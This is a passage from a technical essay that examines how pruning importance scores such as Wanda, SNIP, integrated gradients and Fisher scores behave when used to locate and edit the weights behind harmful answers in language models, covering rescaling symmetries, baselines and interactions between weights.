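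Sun and colleagues compare weights only within rows, which they found consistently better than comparing them across a whole layer in language models, though not in image classifiers. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) do the same in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, taking the same top percentage of each row when they look for weights that matter for safety. This avoids comparing weights with different downstream gradients, but the ranking can't show which rows matter. A row whose output is never used later in the model contributes as many "important" weights as a row on which refusal depends. Pooling the rows doesn't solve the problem, because the scores still leave out the downstream gradient, which is needed to compare weights across rows.

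The ceiling also holds only if $\lVert X_j\rVert_2$ covers every token at which the weight can affect the loss. Wei and colleagues include only the activations on the response, not those on the prompt, because they want the weights that contribute to the response. But the response also depends on what the model computed on the prompt. A weight that is active only on the prompt, perhaps because it helps recognise a harmful request, gets a Wanda score of zero in this version, even though deleting it may change the response. So in this version, even a low score doesn't show that deleting a weight is harmless.

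### Could curvature rescue the score?

Wanda can be read more favourably as still estimating how deleting a weight affects the loss, but from the loss's curvature instead of its slope. Classical pruning theory, which goes back to Optimal Brain Damage in 1989, assumes that training has already brought the slope close to zero, so the increase in loss from deleting a weight comes from the curvature. Sun and colleagues describe Wanda as a revival of this idea, with each layer's own output in place of the training loss.

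Das, Ranjan and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Size*, make the assumptions explicit. They keep both slope and curvature, ignore interactions between weights, and suppose that the loss curves equally with respect to every output of a layer. The cost of deleting a weight $w$ with inputs $x$ and gradient $g$ then becomes

$$\delta E=(|w|\cdot\lVert x\rVert_2)^2-w\,g .$$

The first term is the squared Wanda score. Das and colleagues call uniform curvature a strong assumption and point out that Wanda makes it implicitly. The assumption is that later layers are equally sensitive to every output of the layer, but a safety editor would like to find out how sensitive they are to each one.

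Dropping the second term is also harder to justify in safety editing than in compression. Training brings the slope of the training loss down. A safety editor may instead want to know how the probability of a harmful answer changes, and there is no reason to expect that quantity to be flat in a model that nobody trained to make it so. Das and colleagues restore the gradient in their own score,

$$\alpha\,|W_{ij}|\cdot\lVert G_{ij}\rVert_p+|W_{ij}|\cdot\lVert X_j\rVert_2 ,$$

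where $G_{ij}$ lists the weight's gradients over the calibration samples and $\alpha$ balances the two terms. This compresses models better than Wanda does. *Wanda++* (2025) likewise adds gradients, which it computes over one region of the model at a time. For a safety editor the formula of Das and colleagues still has a gap, because a norm, like SNIP's absolute value, discards the sign.

### One step further downstream

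Ilin and Richtárik tested what happens when the score takes in one more step of the computation. In attention, each position of a text gets a "query" and a "key", two lists of numbers that separate weight matrices produce, and the model multiplies queries by keys to decide which positions should draw on which others. How much a change in a query matters thus depends on the keys it meets. For a query weight, the exact squared cost of deletion, measured on these products, is

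$$S^{Q}_{ij}=W_{ij}^2\,\lVert X_j\rVert_2^2\,\lVert K_i\rVert_2^2 ,$$

where $K_i$ lists the values of the matching key coordinate over all tokens. The new factor is the same for every weight in the row. It leaves the order within rows as it was and affects only comparisons between rows, so Ilin and Richtárik abandoned the row quotas and let all the query and key weights of a block compete.

Across 15 models and nine levels of pruning, the new score preserved the query-key products better than row-wise Wanda in 133 of 135 cases. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, improved in only 103 on the WikiText-2 collection. When the two methods removed 80% of the query and key weights from the largest models, the results were these:

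| Model | Error in products, Wanda | Error in products, QK-Wanda | Perplexity, intact model | Perplexity, Wanda | Perplexity, QK-Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 7.40% | 1.00% | 3.32 | 4.55 | 3.63 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.30% | 0.62% | 3.87 | 4.55 | 4.23 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5.27% | 3.27% | 2.81 | 4.98 | 18.89 |

On Llama-3.1-70B the local error fell by more than a third, but perplexity nearly quadrupled. Much of the damage may come from dropping the row quotas, since plain Wanda without them reached a perplexity of 17.69 on the same model. Mean accuracy on seven tasks fell only from 66.64% to 65.93%, so the harm also depends on the metric. The downstream factor usually helps, lowering WikiText-2 perplexity in 22 of 27 comparisons when Ilin and Richtárik gave both scores the same budget for each matrix. But even a score that measures the local change exactly, and follows it slightly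 further downstream than Wanda does, can mispredict the change in the model's output.

### Three hidden units

A very small network shows how far a local change and its final effect can come apart. Its single input is $x=1$. Three first-layer weights produce the hidden values $h_1=1x$, $h_2=3x$ and $h_3=2x$, and the output is the logit of a harmful answer, the number that the model converts into a probability (the higher the logit, the likelier the answer):

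$$z=4h_1+0h_2-1h_3=4+0-2=2 .$$

| First-layer weight | Wanda score | Logit after deleting it | Change in logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (to $h_1$) | 1 | −2 | −4 |
| 3 (to $h_2$) | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 (to $h_3$) | 2 | 4 | +2 |

Deleting the top-scored weight does nothing, because the output does not depend on $h_2$. Deleting the second-ranked weight makes the harmful answer more likely, because $h_3$ was making it less likely. The only weight whose deletion would reduce the harmful answer's likelihood ranks last. Ranking within rows would not fix this, since each row of this first layer has only one weight. Trained models rarely have output weights of exactly zero, but a small output weight has the same effect to a lesser degree.

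The Wanda score here measures *reachability*, which is how much signal passes through a weight to its own layer's output, regardless of what later layers do with it. An editor wants to know the weight's *causal contribution*, which is how much a specified output of the model changes when the editor alters the weight in a specified way. The weight leading to $h_2$ has the highest reachability in the layer, but its causal contribution to the harmful logit is zero.

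In the last layer, a weight's Wanda score equals the change in the logit from deleting that weight, except for the sign. The output weights are 4, 0 and −1 and their inputs are 1, 3 and 2, so their Wanda scores are 4, 0 and 2. Deleting each weight on its own changes the logit by −4, 0 and +2, respectively. The sizes match because this layer's output is the logit itself. In a language model, the corresponding layer turns the final activations into a logit for every possible next token. Sun and colleagues don't prune that layer.

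This doesn't make Wanda a bad score for compression. If every layer's output stays nearly the same, the model's final output usually will too. Someone compressing a model therefore doesn't need to know what later layers do, but an editor does, because they want to change the final output in a particular direction.

### Two sanity checks by derivation

One can apply the randomisation check of Adebayo and colleagues to Wanda scores without running a model. For a fixed text, a layer's inputs depend only on the text and on earlier layers. Replacing all later layers with random numbers therefore changes neither the layer's weights nor its inputs, so its Wanda scores stay the same even though the model now produces gibberish. In a model of 32 blocks, one could randomise the last 31 without altering a single score in the first. The scores would change if the randomised model wrote its own responses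 for the calibration set, because the text would then be different.

Randomising the layer itself, or one before it, does change the scores. A layer's Wanda scores therefore depend only on that layer and the ones before it. Binder and colleagues' objection, that large activations in the lower layers survive randomisation, could justify scores that remain similar, but not scores that remain identical when the output is no longer related to the original. Attribution scores for images can also stay nearly the same after randomisation. In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), one method's scores from before and after the randomisation of an image classifier's last three layers had a rank correlation of about 1.00, though a different measure of similarity did change.

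Wanda also fails the other check, which is whether the scores change when the output under study changes. Its formula has no term for the output, so the same text gives the same scores whether one is looking for the weights that make the model comply with a request, refuse it, or answer in French.

Editors specify a behaviour by choosing text that shows it, such as harmful questions with harmful answers. This choice affects the scores only through the norms $\lVert X_j\rVert_2$, and all the weights attached to input $j$ share the same norm. The norms measure how active each input was while the model read a harmful answer, but editors need to know whether a weight made that answer more likely. The norms would be the same whether the later layers made the answer certain or ruled it out.

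### How SNIP differs

Unlike Wanda, SNIP takes account of the output. *SNIP* (Lee, Ajanthan and Torr, 2018) gives every connection an imaginary switch, set to 1 for on and 0 for off, and measures how fast the loss changes as the switch starts to move away from 1. This rate is the weight times its gradient. According to the paper, it depends on the weights, the dataset and the loss function. Randomising later layers or choosing a different loss therefore generally changes the scores. In the three-unit network, the SNIP scores of the first-layer weights with respect to the logit are 4, 0 and 2, which are the true sizes of their effects. Swapping the first two output weights changes the logit to $0h_1+4h_2-h_3$ and the SNIP scores to 0, 12 and 2, but the Wanda scores are still 1, 3 and 2.

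The formula also limits SNIP's sensitivity. The weight and its input remain factors in the score, so some of the original ranking may survive even when the gradient becomes noise. Adebayo and colleagues saw this with gradient times input when they ignored the signs. More seriously, SNIP drops the sign, so replacing the loss with its negative leaves every score unchanged. In the original network, the third weight's score of 2 doesn't show that deleting it does harm. The signed scores are 4, 0 and −2, and they reverse when the target is reversed.

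Lee and colleagues had a good reason to drop the sign. They pruned networks before training, when a connection with a strong effect on the loss in either direction was worth keeping because it could still become useful during training. That reason no longer applies when choosing which weights to remove from a trained model.

### Changing the target in an experiment

*The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (Mishra, 2026) shows how much the choice of target can matter when a score does depend on it. Mishra tested four small language models that reason step by step before answering school mathematics problems. He scored each attention head by replacing its output with its average and measuring how much the loss rose. One version measured the loss on the final-answer tokens, and another measured it on the reasoning tokens. The two rankings of the heads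 agreed only weakly, with rank correlations between 0.12 and 0.35.

This is because the models state the answer within their reasoning. By the time they reach the final answer they only have to copy it, so the loss on those tokens is close to zero and heads can barely affect it. Mishra then removed enough of the lowest-ranked heads to halve accuracy under the ranking from reasoning tokens. Using the ranking from answer tokens instead lowered accuracy by a further 27.6 percentage points on one 1.5-billion-parameter model and 32.2 on another. Results on two 7-billion-parameter models varied too much between runs to show which ranking was better. A score from weight magnitudes alone did badly everywhere. On the first 1.5-billion-parameter model, it reduced accuracy from 63% to 1.2%.

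The comparison between answer and reasoning tokens uses the same text and changes only the target. Wanda scores computed over the whole text would therefore have been the same whatever the target.

Mishra's other main result is a reason not to simply replace reachability with measured causal contributions. When Mishra deleted single neurons in the feed-forward layers of one model, the typical effect on the loss was smaller than the computation's rounding error, and rankings from two halves of the calibration data barely agreed. Rankings became reproducible only for groups of about 100 neurons. The effects were also not additive. In 90% of the groups Mishra tested, deleting the whole group raised the loss even though the members' separate effects summed to a reduction. A single weight is only part of a neuron, so its causal contribution may often be too small to measure.

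Wanda scores are easy to measure and barely change from one calibration sample to the next, but that stability does not make them causal. Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) found in *Faithfulness to Refusal* that Wanda scores summed over rows were extremely stable but poorly predicted which rows a model could do without.

### Shuffled masks and random tickets

Pruning researchers ran into a similar problem when they asked whether importance scores pick out particular weights. *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2020) examined SNIP, plain magnitude, GraSP and SynFlow on image classifiers. Each method scores the weights of an untrained network and deletes the lowest-scoring ones before training. The researchers shuffled the positions of the deleted weights within each layer, so that every layer lost the same number of weights but different ones. If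 the scores had found the right weights, accuracy should have dropped, but with all four methods it stayed the same or rose. Drawing new initial values for the surviving weights didn't reduce accuracy either, so the useful information in the scores was how many weights to delete from each layer.

They also inverted the rankings and deleted the highest-scored weights. This lowered accuracy for magnitude, SNIP and SynFlow, as it should, but GraSP worked equally well with its ranking inverted. SNIP therefore passed the inversion test despite failing the shuffling test, probably because inverting the scores also changes how many weights each layer loses. So a difference in accuracy between deleting the top and the bottom of a ranking doesn't prove that the score can choose well *within* a layer. Testing that requires a layer-matched control, a random selection that takes as many weights from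 each layer as the score does.

Su, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Sanity-Checking Pruning Methods*, came closer to the randomisation checks of feature attribution. They computed SNIP and GraSP scores on data with random labels and scrambled pixels, then trained the pruned networks on the true data. These networks did as well as networks pruned using the true data. The same held for "lottery tickets", which are networks pruned by the magnitudes of their trained weights and then reset to their initial values. Su and colleagues then pruned without any scores, choosing a simple proportion for each layer and deleting weights at random. They called the results random tickets. With 90% of the weights removed, a random ticket of the VGG19 network reached 93.77% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, compared with 93.65% for SNIP and 93.70% for the full network.

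These results do not show that SNIP scores ignore the data, because Su and colleagues judged the networks by their accuracy after retraining and did not compare the scores. The scores may have changed a great deal on corrupted data without affecting that accuracy, because training can make good use of almost any selection of untrained weights. In support of this, Singh and Liu (2021) found in *Why is Pruning at Initialization Immune to Reinitializing and Shuffling?* that shuffling or redrawing the remaining weights hardly changed their distribution in each layer.

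These results apply only partly to safety editing, because editors score trained models and often do not retrain them. Frankle and colleagues found that SNIP, SynFlow and magnitude all pruned a network better once it had trained for a while, and that shuffling their choices then did more harm. Su and colleagues found that one method passed their checks, but it prunes networks after training and resets them only partway. Later methods can pass even when they prune at the start. *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* (2025) reports that its method does. Layer proportions also cannot explain why Wanda compresses language models better than magnitude does. Sun and colleagues removed the same share of weights from every layer with both scores, so the difference must come from which weights each score chose.

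The need for a control carries over fully. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) uses one for language models when studying the effect of deleting 1,000 targeted weights. Within each weight matrix, it sorts the weights into ten bins by magnitude and randomly draws as many untargeted weights from each bin as the target set has there. The random set then has the same number of weights in each matrix as the target set, and their magnitudes match closely. For Wanda, this control is stricter than matching by layer alone. Magnitude is one of the two factors in Wanda's score, so a high-scoring set may beat a random one because its weights are large. Matching for magnitude removes most of that advantage and tests what the activations add.

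### The same output by another route

When pruning a model by its scores leaves the output unchanged, the surviving parts are not necessarily the ones that produced the original output. Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021) show this in *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*. They studied attempts to explain an image classifier's response to one picture by finding the smallest set of neurons that still gives the same response.

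Their argument depends on dead neurons, whose activation is zero for the picture in question. With zero as the baseline, a dead neuron contributes nothing to the original response. But deleting an active neuron changes the inputs to the next layer, where some dead neurons may become active. The pruned network can then produce the same output through a path that the original network did not use.

To show that this can happen on a large scale, Khakzar and colleagues wrote a pruning procedure that deliberately looks for such routes. It repeatedly deletes the lowest-scoring neuron that is still active and leaves dead neurons in place. They ran it on VGG-16, a classifier of photographs, with 1,000 images. When a tenth of the neurons remained, about 69% of them had been dead in the original network. They built the procedure to fail, so this result shows only what is possible. A more informative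 result comes from distillation guided routing, a published method that learns how far to open or close a gate on each neuron. At its usual starting point, about 8% of the neurons it selected had been dead, and starting from random gates made the problem worse.

Khakzar and colleagues propose choosing neurons by their contribution instead, measured by either activation times gradient or integrated gradients applied to neurons. Both measures give a dead neuron a score of zero. When they used the selected neurons to explain which pixels mattered, the explanations changed as they randomised the network's layers, so the method passed Adebayo and colleagues' check. In an earlier paper (2019), Khakzar and colleagues used activation times gradient to prune networks for single images, and found that they could remove about half the neurons without changing the output.

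Wanda avoids this fault because it gives a score of zero to any weight whose input is always zero on the calibration set. But successful compression doesn't show which weights the original model relied on. If a language model still works after losing the half of its weights that Wanda ranks lowest, this shows only that the remaining weights are sufficient.

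## Which axioms apply when weights are scored instead of inputs?

Most of the axioms for inputs also apply to weights if one holds the text fixed and varies the weights. Let $F(\theta)$ be one model output as a function of the weights $\theta$, such as the logit of a harmful answer, averaged over the calibration set, and let $\theta'$ be the baseline weights. Depending on which axiom a score violates, an editor may change the wrong weights, or the scores may only add up to the wrong total.

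### Useless weights and overlooked weights

Under the dummy axiom, a weight on which $F$ does not depend scores zero. Wanda violates it by giving a nonzero score to the weight leading to $h_2$ in the three-weight network. Deleting such a weight does no damage, but it counts toward the number of weights the editor may delete. Freezing a useless weight while a customer fine-tunes the rest is less wasteful, so the axiom matters most to editors who delete weights.

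For a single weight, Sensitivity (a) requires a non-zero score whenever moving only that weight to its baseline value changes $F$. With a baseline of zero, Wanda satisfies this if its norm covers every token. The score is then zero only if the weight is zero or its input is zero at every token, and in both cases deleting the weight changes nothing on the calibration texts.

By contrast, SNIP and the signed score satisfy the dummy axiom, because the gradient is zero if $F$ does not depend on the weight. But like other gradient scores, they are close to zero once the output has saturated, even for weights that matter. This happened with Mishra's answer tokens, where the loss was already close to zero. It will also happen if an editor targets the probability of a harmful answer that the model is almost certain to give. Targeting the logit avoids saturation in the final probability, but not in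 earlier layers.

An editor needs linearity to combine the scores for two outputs when the target is a difference, such as the logit of a harmful answer minus the logit of a refusal. Suppose one weight has signed scores of 5 for both logits, and another has 5 for the harmful answer and −5 for the refusal. To first order, deleting the first weight leaves the difference unchanged, and deleting the second lowers it by 10. SNIP discards the signs, so both weights score 5 for each logit, and subtracting the refusal score from the harmful-answer score gives zero for both weights.

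Every score discussed here satisfies the symmetry axiom, which requires interchangeable weights to get equal scores. A network's hidden units can also be reordered without changing its function. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) gives the exact rule for doing this, and under that rule every score moves with its unit.

### The same function from different weights

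Implementation invariance cannot hold literally for weights. Two networks that compute the same function may have different numbers of weights, and even if they have the same number, the function doesn't determine which weight in one corresponds to which in the other. Rescaling invariance is a weaker requirement that can apply to weights. It requires their scores to stay the same when the weights are rescaled without changing the network's function.

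In the three-weight network, multiply the weight leading into $h_1$ by 10 and divide the weight leading out of it by 10. The logit is still

$$z=0.4\cdot 10+0\cdot 3-1\cdot 2=2,$$

and it stays the same for every other input too. The trick also works if the hidden units are ReLUs, because multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. The scores change as follows:

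| Weight | Magnitude | Wanda score | Gradient of logit | Weight times gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Into $h_1$ | 1 → 10 | 1 → 10 | 4 → 0.4 | 4 → 4 |
| Into $h_2$ | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Into $h_3$ | 2 | 2 | −1 | −2 |
| Out of $h_1$ | 4 → 0.4 | 4 → 4 | 1 → 10 | 4 → 4 |
| Out of $h_2$ | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Out of $h_3$ | 1 | 2 | 2 | −2 |

If all six weights are ranked together by Wanda score, rescaling moves the weight into $h_1$ from fifth place to first, although the model behaves exactly as before. The order within each row stays the same, because multiplying a unit's incoming weights by $c$ multiplies every Wanda score in that row by $c$, and in the next layer the smaller weight and the larger input cancel. Ranking by magnitude alone can change the order even within a row, as when the output weights 4 and 1 become 0.4 and 1. Weight times gradient stays the same for every weight, because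 the gradient shrinks by the same factor as the weight grows. The stable order of Wanda scores within rows is a reason to use Wanda's row quotas that doesn't depend on how well they compress a model.

Pruning with a score that is not invariant to rescaling can greatly reduce accuracy. Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024), in *A rescaling-invariant Lipschitz bound based on path-metrics for modern ReLU network parameterizations*, multiplied channels of a trained image classifier by 1, 128 or 4,096 at random and compensated in the next layer. They then deleted the 80% of weights with the smallest magnitudes and retrained. Accuracy was 15.8%, compared with 66.5% when they pruned the same classifier without rescaling it. With only 20% deleted, the difference was 0.3 percentage points. The factors are far larger than would occur by accident, so the experiment does not show how much accuracy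 is usually lost.

Their own score adds up, over every path from input to output that passes through a weight, the product of the absolute weights along the path. It is invariant by construction, and accuracy at 80% was 66.0% with or without rescaling. But it uses no text, no target and no signs, so it measures reachability all the way to the output instead of to the end of one layer. A weight that suppresses harmful answers scores as high as one that promotes them. (The theory also leaves out attention.)

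Scores that use only the gradient are just as sensitive to rescaling. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026) proves that if one can rescale a set of components independently and none has a zero gradient, one can choose scaling factors that produce any ranking by gradient norm. Kim then rescaled attention heads in trained text classifiers and checked that the predictions stayed the same. In the median of 66 comparisons, only one of the original top three heads remained in the top three.

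The most striking case was an ELECTRA model that classifies the sentiment of film reviews. Kim removed the 22 lowest-ranked heads from the original model and from a rescaled version that made identical predictions. The two selections differed in four heads. After the removal, accuracy was 50.92%, about chance, for the original and 94.84% for the rescaled version. Multiplying the norm of the gradient by the norm of the weights made the rankings agree in all 66 comparisons. Balancing the paired matrices to equal size before computing the gradient did the same, though Kim notes that the two versions can still agree on a bad selection. Invariance improves a ranking only by removing an arbitrary influence on it.

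A model that needs a safety edit may have been rescaled before it is scored. Kim found that eight public models needed factors of only 0.837 to 1.077 to balance their paired matrices, but engineers who store weights at lower precision often rescale a model first because this leaves its function unchanged. If they do so before someone computes the scores, the scores will depend on the scaling factors they chose. In one of Kim's tests, even mild rescaling changed accuracy after pruning by 17.9 points on one task, though by less than one point on another.

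### Which symmetries does a transformer have?

Language models contain several pairs of matrices that can trade scale in this way. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Trajectory*, lists them:

| Part of the model | Multiply by $c$ | Divide by $c$ |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, deciding where to look | A head's query weights | Its key weights |
| Attention, passing on content | A head's value weights | Its output weights |
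| Feed-forward layer with ReLU | Incoming weights | Outgoing weights |
| Feed-forward layer with a gate (SwiGLU) | "Up" weights | "Down" weights |
| Feed-forward layer with GELU | No exact pair | |

When several query heads share one key head, as in many recent models, they must also share one scaling factor. GELU, a smoothed version of ReLU, has no exact pair because doubling its input does not double its output.

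By the same derivation as before, each of these exchanges preserves Wanda's ranking within rows but can change its ranking across rows. QK-Wanda avoids this by multiplying a query weight's score by the size of the corresponding keys. When the queries grow by a factor of $c$, the keys shrink by the same factor and the score is unchanged, so query weights from different rows can be compared meaningfully. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) applies the same idea to ReLU units. It proves that rescaling can arbitrarily reorder a ranking based on activation variance, and that multiplying the variance by the squared size of the outgoing weights prevents this. This protects only against rescaling the scored units themselves. Rescaling units in the next layer changes the size of the outgoing weights, and therefore the score, unless that layer is the output.

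Other symmetries mix weights together. According to *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025), any invertible matrix and its inverse can be inserted between an attention head's value and output weights without changing the head's output. *ARO* (2026) describes a symmetry that involves the whole model. RMSNorm, which rescales activations to a standard size, commutes with rotations of the residual stream, the list of numbers that every block reads and adds to. The stream can therefore be rotated, and the matrices that read from or write to it counter-rotated, without changing the model's output.

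After a rotation, each new weight is a combination of many old ones, so no score for single weights can be invariant under such a change. However, the sum of weight times gradient over a whole matrix is the same before and after. It is therefore easier to say that a head or a matrix contributes to a behaviour than to say that a single weight does.

*DenoiseRotator* (Gu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses this freedom to train rotations that concentrate the importance scores on fewer weights, then prunes as usual. With half the weights of LLaMA-3-8B removed by Wanda, perplexity was 9.86 without rotation and 7.82 with it, against 6.14 for the intact model. For magnitude pruning of Qwen2.5-72B, rotation reduced perplexity from 734 to 5.37. The rotated models also store an extra, unpruned matrix per layer, which adds about 6.7% to the parameter count of LLaMA-3-8B. Rotation is useful for compression,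 but it makes it hard to call a particular weight "responsible" for harmful answers, since a rotation can spread that weight over thousands of others while the model's answers stay exactly the same.

The factors of a low-rank adapter can also be rewritten without changing its effect, because $BA=(BG)(G^{-1}A)$ for any invertible matrix $G$. Suppose an editor computes Wanda scores for the entries of $A$ and $B$ separately, pools them, and selects the highest. Doubling $B$ and halving $A$ halves the scores in $A$ and leaves those in $B$ unchanged, so the editor selects more weights from $B$ even though the adapter's effect is the same. If Antidote's mask covers the two factors, its selection may depend on how they happen to be scaled. Kim found in six trained adapters that rewriting the factors could change which components were expendable according to a gradient score, even though the predictions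 were identical. Scoring the entries of the product $BA$ avoids the problem.

### Adding the scores up

Completeness requires the scores to sum to $F(\theta)-F(\theta')$. In the three-weight network, the signed scores in both the first and second layers are 4, 0 and −2, so each layer's scores sum to 2, the logit. Adding all six scores gives 4, which counts the logit twice.

*Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow* (Tanaka, Yamins and colleagues, 2020) proves that in networks built from ReLUs or similar units, the signed scores of the weights entering a hidden unit have the same sum as those of the weights leaving it. Every set of weights that exactly separates the input from the output has the same total score. In a network with $L$ layers and no biases, the scores of all the weights therefore sum to $L$ times the output.

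The general law does not carry over to transformers, whose attention and normalisation steps are not of this kind. But the exchanges of scale give a version that does. Since $F(cW_Q,\,W_K/c)$ is the same for every $c$, its derivative at $c=1$ is zero, and so

$$\sum W_Q\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial W_Q}=\sum W_K\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial W_K},$$

where each sum runs over one head's weights, biases included. The same holds for value and output weights, and for up and down weights. Someone who adds the scores of a head's queries to those of its keys has counted one dependence twice.

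Multiplying every score by the same positive factor doesn't change their ranking. The double counting matters when someone reports that a set of weights accounts for, say, 30% of a harmful logit, or compares a group of weights in one layer with a group that spans two.

Another consequence of conservation does affect ranking. If every layer has the same total score, larger layers have lower average scores. Tanaka and colleagues found this pattern for SNIP too, and they use it to explain why removing the lowest-scoring weights across the network can empty the largest layer while other layers still have weights that could be removed. They propose as an axiom that a pruning method should never empty a layer when it can avoid doing so. Safety edits seldom delete enough weights to empty a layer, but selecting the highest-scoring weights across the network will tend to take too many from small layers.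 This is another reason to compare the result with a layer-matched control.

Integrated gradients restores the right total if all the weights move together from zero to their actual values. In a ReLU network with $L$ layers and no biases, $F(\alpha\theta)=\alpha^L F(\theta)$, so each weight's score is $1/L$ times its signed score. In the three-weight network, the scores are 2, 0 and −1 in each layer, which sum to 2 overall. Because the ranking is the same as the signed score's, an editor who only wants a ranking gains nothing from the extra computation in such networks. In a transformer, the two rankings can differ.

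Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) point out in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* that completeness alone does not imply sensitivity (a), since a method could credit the change in output to items that stayed at their baseline values. Completeness does imply sensitivity (a) for methods, such as integrated gradients, that give zero to any item at its baseline value.

Some researchers doubt that completeness is desirable. Apollo Research's *Interpretability*, a post defending integrated gradients for a network's internal layers, lists it as an axiom. A commenter replied that no sensible method satisfies it, and one answer was that scores without some such limit are hardly attributions. An editor needs completeness to divide up responsibility for a behaviour, but not to choose which weights to delete.

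### Zero, or the weights before fine-tuning?

A score measured from a baseline of zero estimates the effect of deleting a weight, while a score measured from the weight's value before fine-tuning estimates the effect of restoring that value. The two baselines can rank weights in opposite orders. Suppose fine-tuning moved one weight from 2.0 to 2.1 and another from −0.1 to 0.4, and the harmful logit has a gradient of 1 with respect to both. The signed scores are 2.1 and 0.4 when measured from zero, but 0.1 and 0.5 when measured from the earlier values. An editor needs the zero baseline to delete weights and the earlier values to restore them, because a mismatched baseline ranks the weights for a different edit.

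For a model that fine-tuning has damaged, the earlier weights have two further advantages as a baseline. First, the difference $F(\theta)-F(\theta')$ is the increase in harmfulness that the provider wants to explain. The difference from an all-zero model would include the effects of everything the model has learned. Second, the models on the straight line between the two sets of weights are more likely to work. A language model with every weight scaled to a third of its value, as on the line from the all-zero model, probably produces nonsense, and its gradients are of little use for explaining the real model. The drawback of using the earlier weights is that the scores can only explain harm that fine-tuning introduced, not harmful behavior the original model already had.

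Nobody has a general rule for choosing a baseline. Apollo Research considered zero and the average activation for internal layers and said they had no principled way to decide between them. With the average, total scores stop matching from one layer to the next, because a layer's average output is usually not its output on the average input. Choosing is easier for someone editing weights, because the planned edit already sets the value each weight will take.

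In "Separate the Wheat from the Chaff", Wu and colleagues use the weights from before fine-tuning throughout. They first subtract the weights of a deliberately unaligned copy from those of the aligned model to get a "safety vector". They suspect a fine-tuning change if its sign is opposite to that of the safety vector's entry for the same weight. They rank the suspect changes by a Fisher score, the average squared gradient of the log-probability of refusing a harmful question, computed on the aligned model. They then restore the weights with the highest-ranked changes to their earlier values and adjust the remaining weights to preserve task performance.

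On Llama-2-7b-chat fine-tuned on school mathematics, the method raised the average safety score on harmful questions from 80.1 to 99.6, and under jailbreak attacks from 35.3 to 79.7, while accuracy in mathematics fell from 43.1% to 42.9%. RESTA, which adds a safety vector to every weight without choosing among them, had safety scores of 99.3 and 77.0 and an accuracy of 41.9%. The two methods differ in more than how they select weights, but the small gap suggests that most of the safety gain can come from moving the weights in a safe direction, and that choosing which weights to move adds a little safety and preserves some accuracy.

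The sign test survives rescaling, because both changes grow or shrink together. The Fisher ranking does not. Multiplying a weight by $c$ divides its squared gradient by $c^2$. The ranking also leaves out how far fine-tuning moved the weight, so a weight that hardly changed can come first even though restoring it achieves almost nothing. Near the aligned model, the natural second-order estimate of the damage from a change $\delta_i$ is $\tfrac12 \hat F_i\delta_i^2$, where $\hat F_i$ is the Fisher score. Ranking by that product would repair both faults. (Another score, Expected Safety Impact, does scale by the weight's likely change.)

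Whatever the formula, a score based on the change in weights can still depend on scale, because the usual training algorithms produce a different model if the weights are rescaled before fine-tuning. Kim resumed training a 124-million-parameter model from two versions with nearly the same loss, one of them rescaled, and the rescaled version ended with a perplexity 3.78 higher. The score is invariant only when both checkpoints are rescaled after fine-tuning, by the same factors.

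### Weights that act together

A score for a single weight cannot show what happens when several weights change at once. Let $a$ and $b$ be two weights, both equal to 1. Either weight receives an input of 1 when it acts first in the chain. All three functions below equal 1 at $a = b = 1$ and 0 when both weights are zero.

| Output | Change from deleting one | Change from deleting both | Wanda, each | Weight times gradient, each | Integrated gradients, each |
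|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\min(1,a+b)$ | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| $(a+b)/2$ | −½ | −1 | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| $ab$ | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | ½ |

In the first case, either weight alone is enough to maintain the output. Weight times gradient gives each a score of zero, which is correct for deleting one weight at a time, but an editor who relied on these scores would leave both weights in place. Integrated gradients increases both weights together from zero. The output rises until each weight reaches ½ and then stays flat, so each weight gets a score of ½, and the scores add up to the effect of deleting both.

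But integrated gradients also gives ½ in the other two cases, so it cannot distinguish a pair of backups from a pair that must work together. Weight times gradient distinguishes all three cases, though its scores add up to the wrong total in two of them. Wanda gives 1 every time. Because it ignores later layers, it happens to avoid saturation here, but it also gives equally high scores to weights that have no effect.

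Integrated gradients also gives each backup weight a lower score when there are more backups. If ten backup weights together contribute $\min(1,\,w_1+\dots+w_{10})$ to the harmful logit, each gets a score of 0.1. A single weight that adds 0.2 to the logit then ranks above all ten, although together they add 1. An editor who deletes the top-ranked weight removes the 0.2 contribution and leaves the larger one in place.

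Opposing effects can even cancel completely, leaving a weight with a score of zero. If $F=2ab-a$ and both weights are 1, deleting $a$ lowers the output from 1 to 0. But the gradient with respect to $a$ rises from −1 to 1 along the path from zero and averages zero, so integrated gradients gives $a$ a score of zero. The Shapley value of $a$ is also zero. The scores still add up to the right total but rank the weights wrongly, which is the reverse of the problem with double counting.

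### Scores that take interactions into account

Second-order scores add the curvature of the loss. If $g_i$ is the gradient for weight $w_i$, and $h_{ij}$ is the rate at which that gradient changes as $w_j$ changes, deleting a set $D$ of weights changes the loss by about

$$-\sum_{i\in D}w_ig_i+\frac12\sum_{i,j\in D}w_iw_jh_{ij}.$$

Optimal Brain Damage drops the first sum and every term that links two different weights, which leaves a score of $\tfrac12h_{ii}w_i^2$. Optimal Brain Surgeon keeps the links between weights and lets the remaining weights adjust to make up for the deletion. Its score is

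$$\frac{w_i^2}{2[H^{-1}]_{ii}},$$

where $H$ is the matrix of all the $h_{ij}$.

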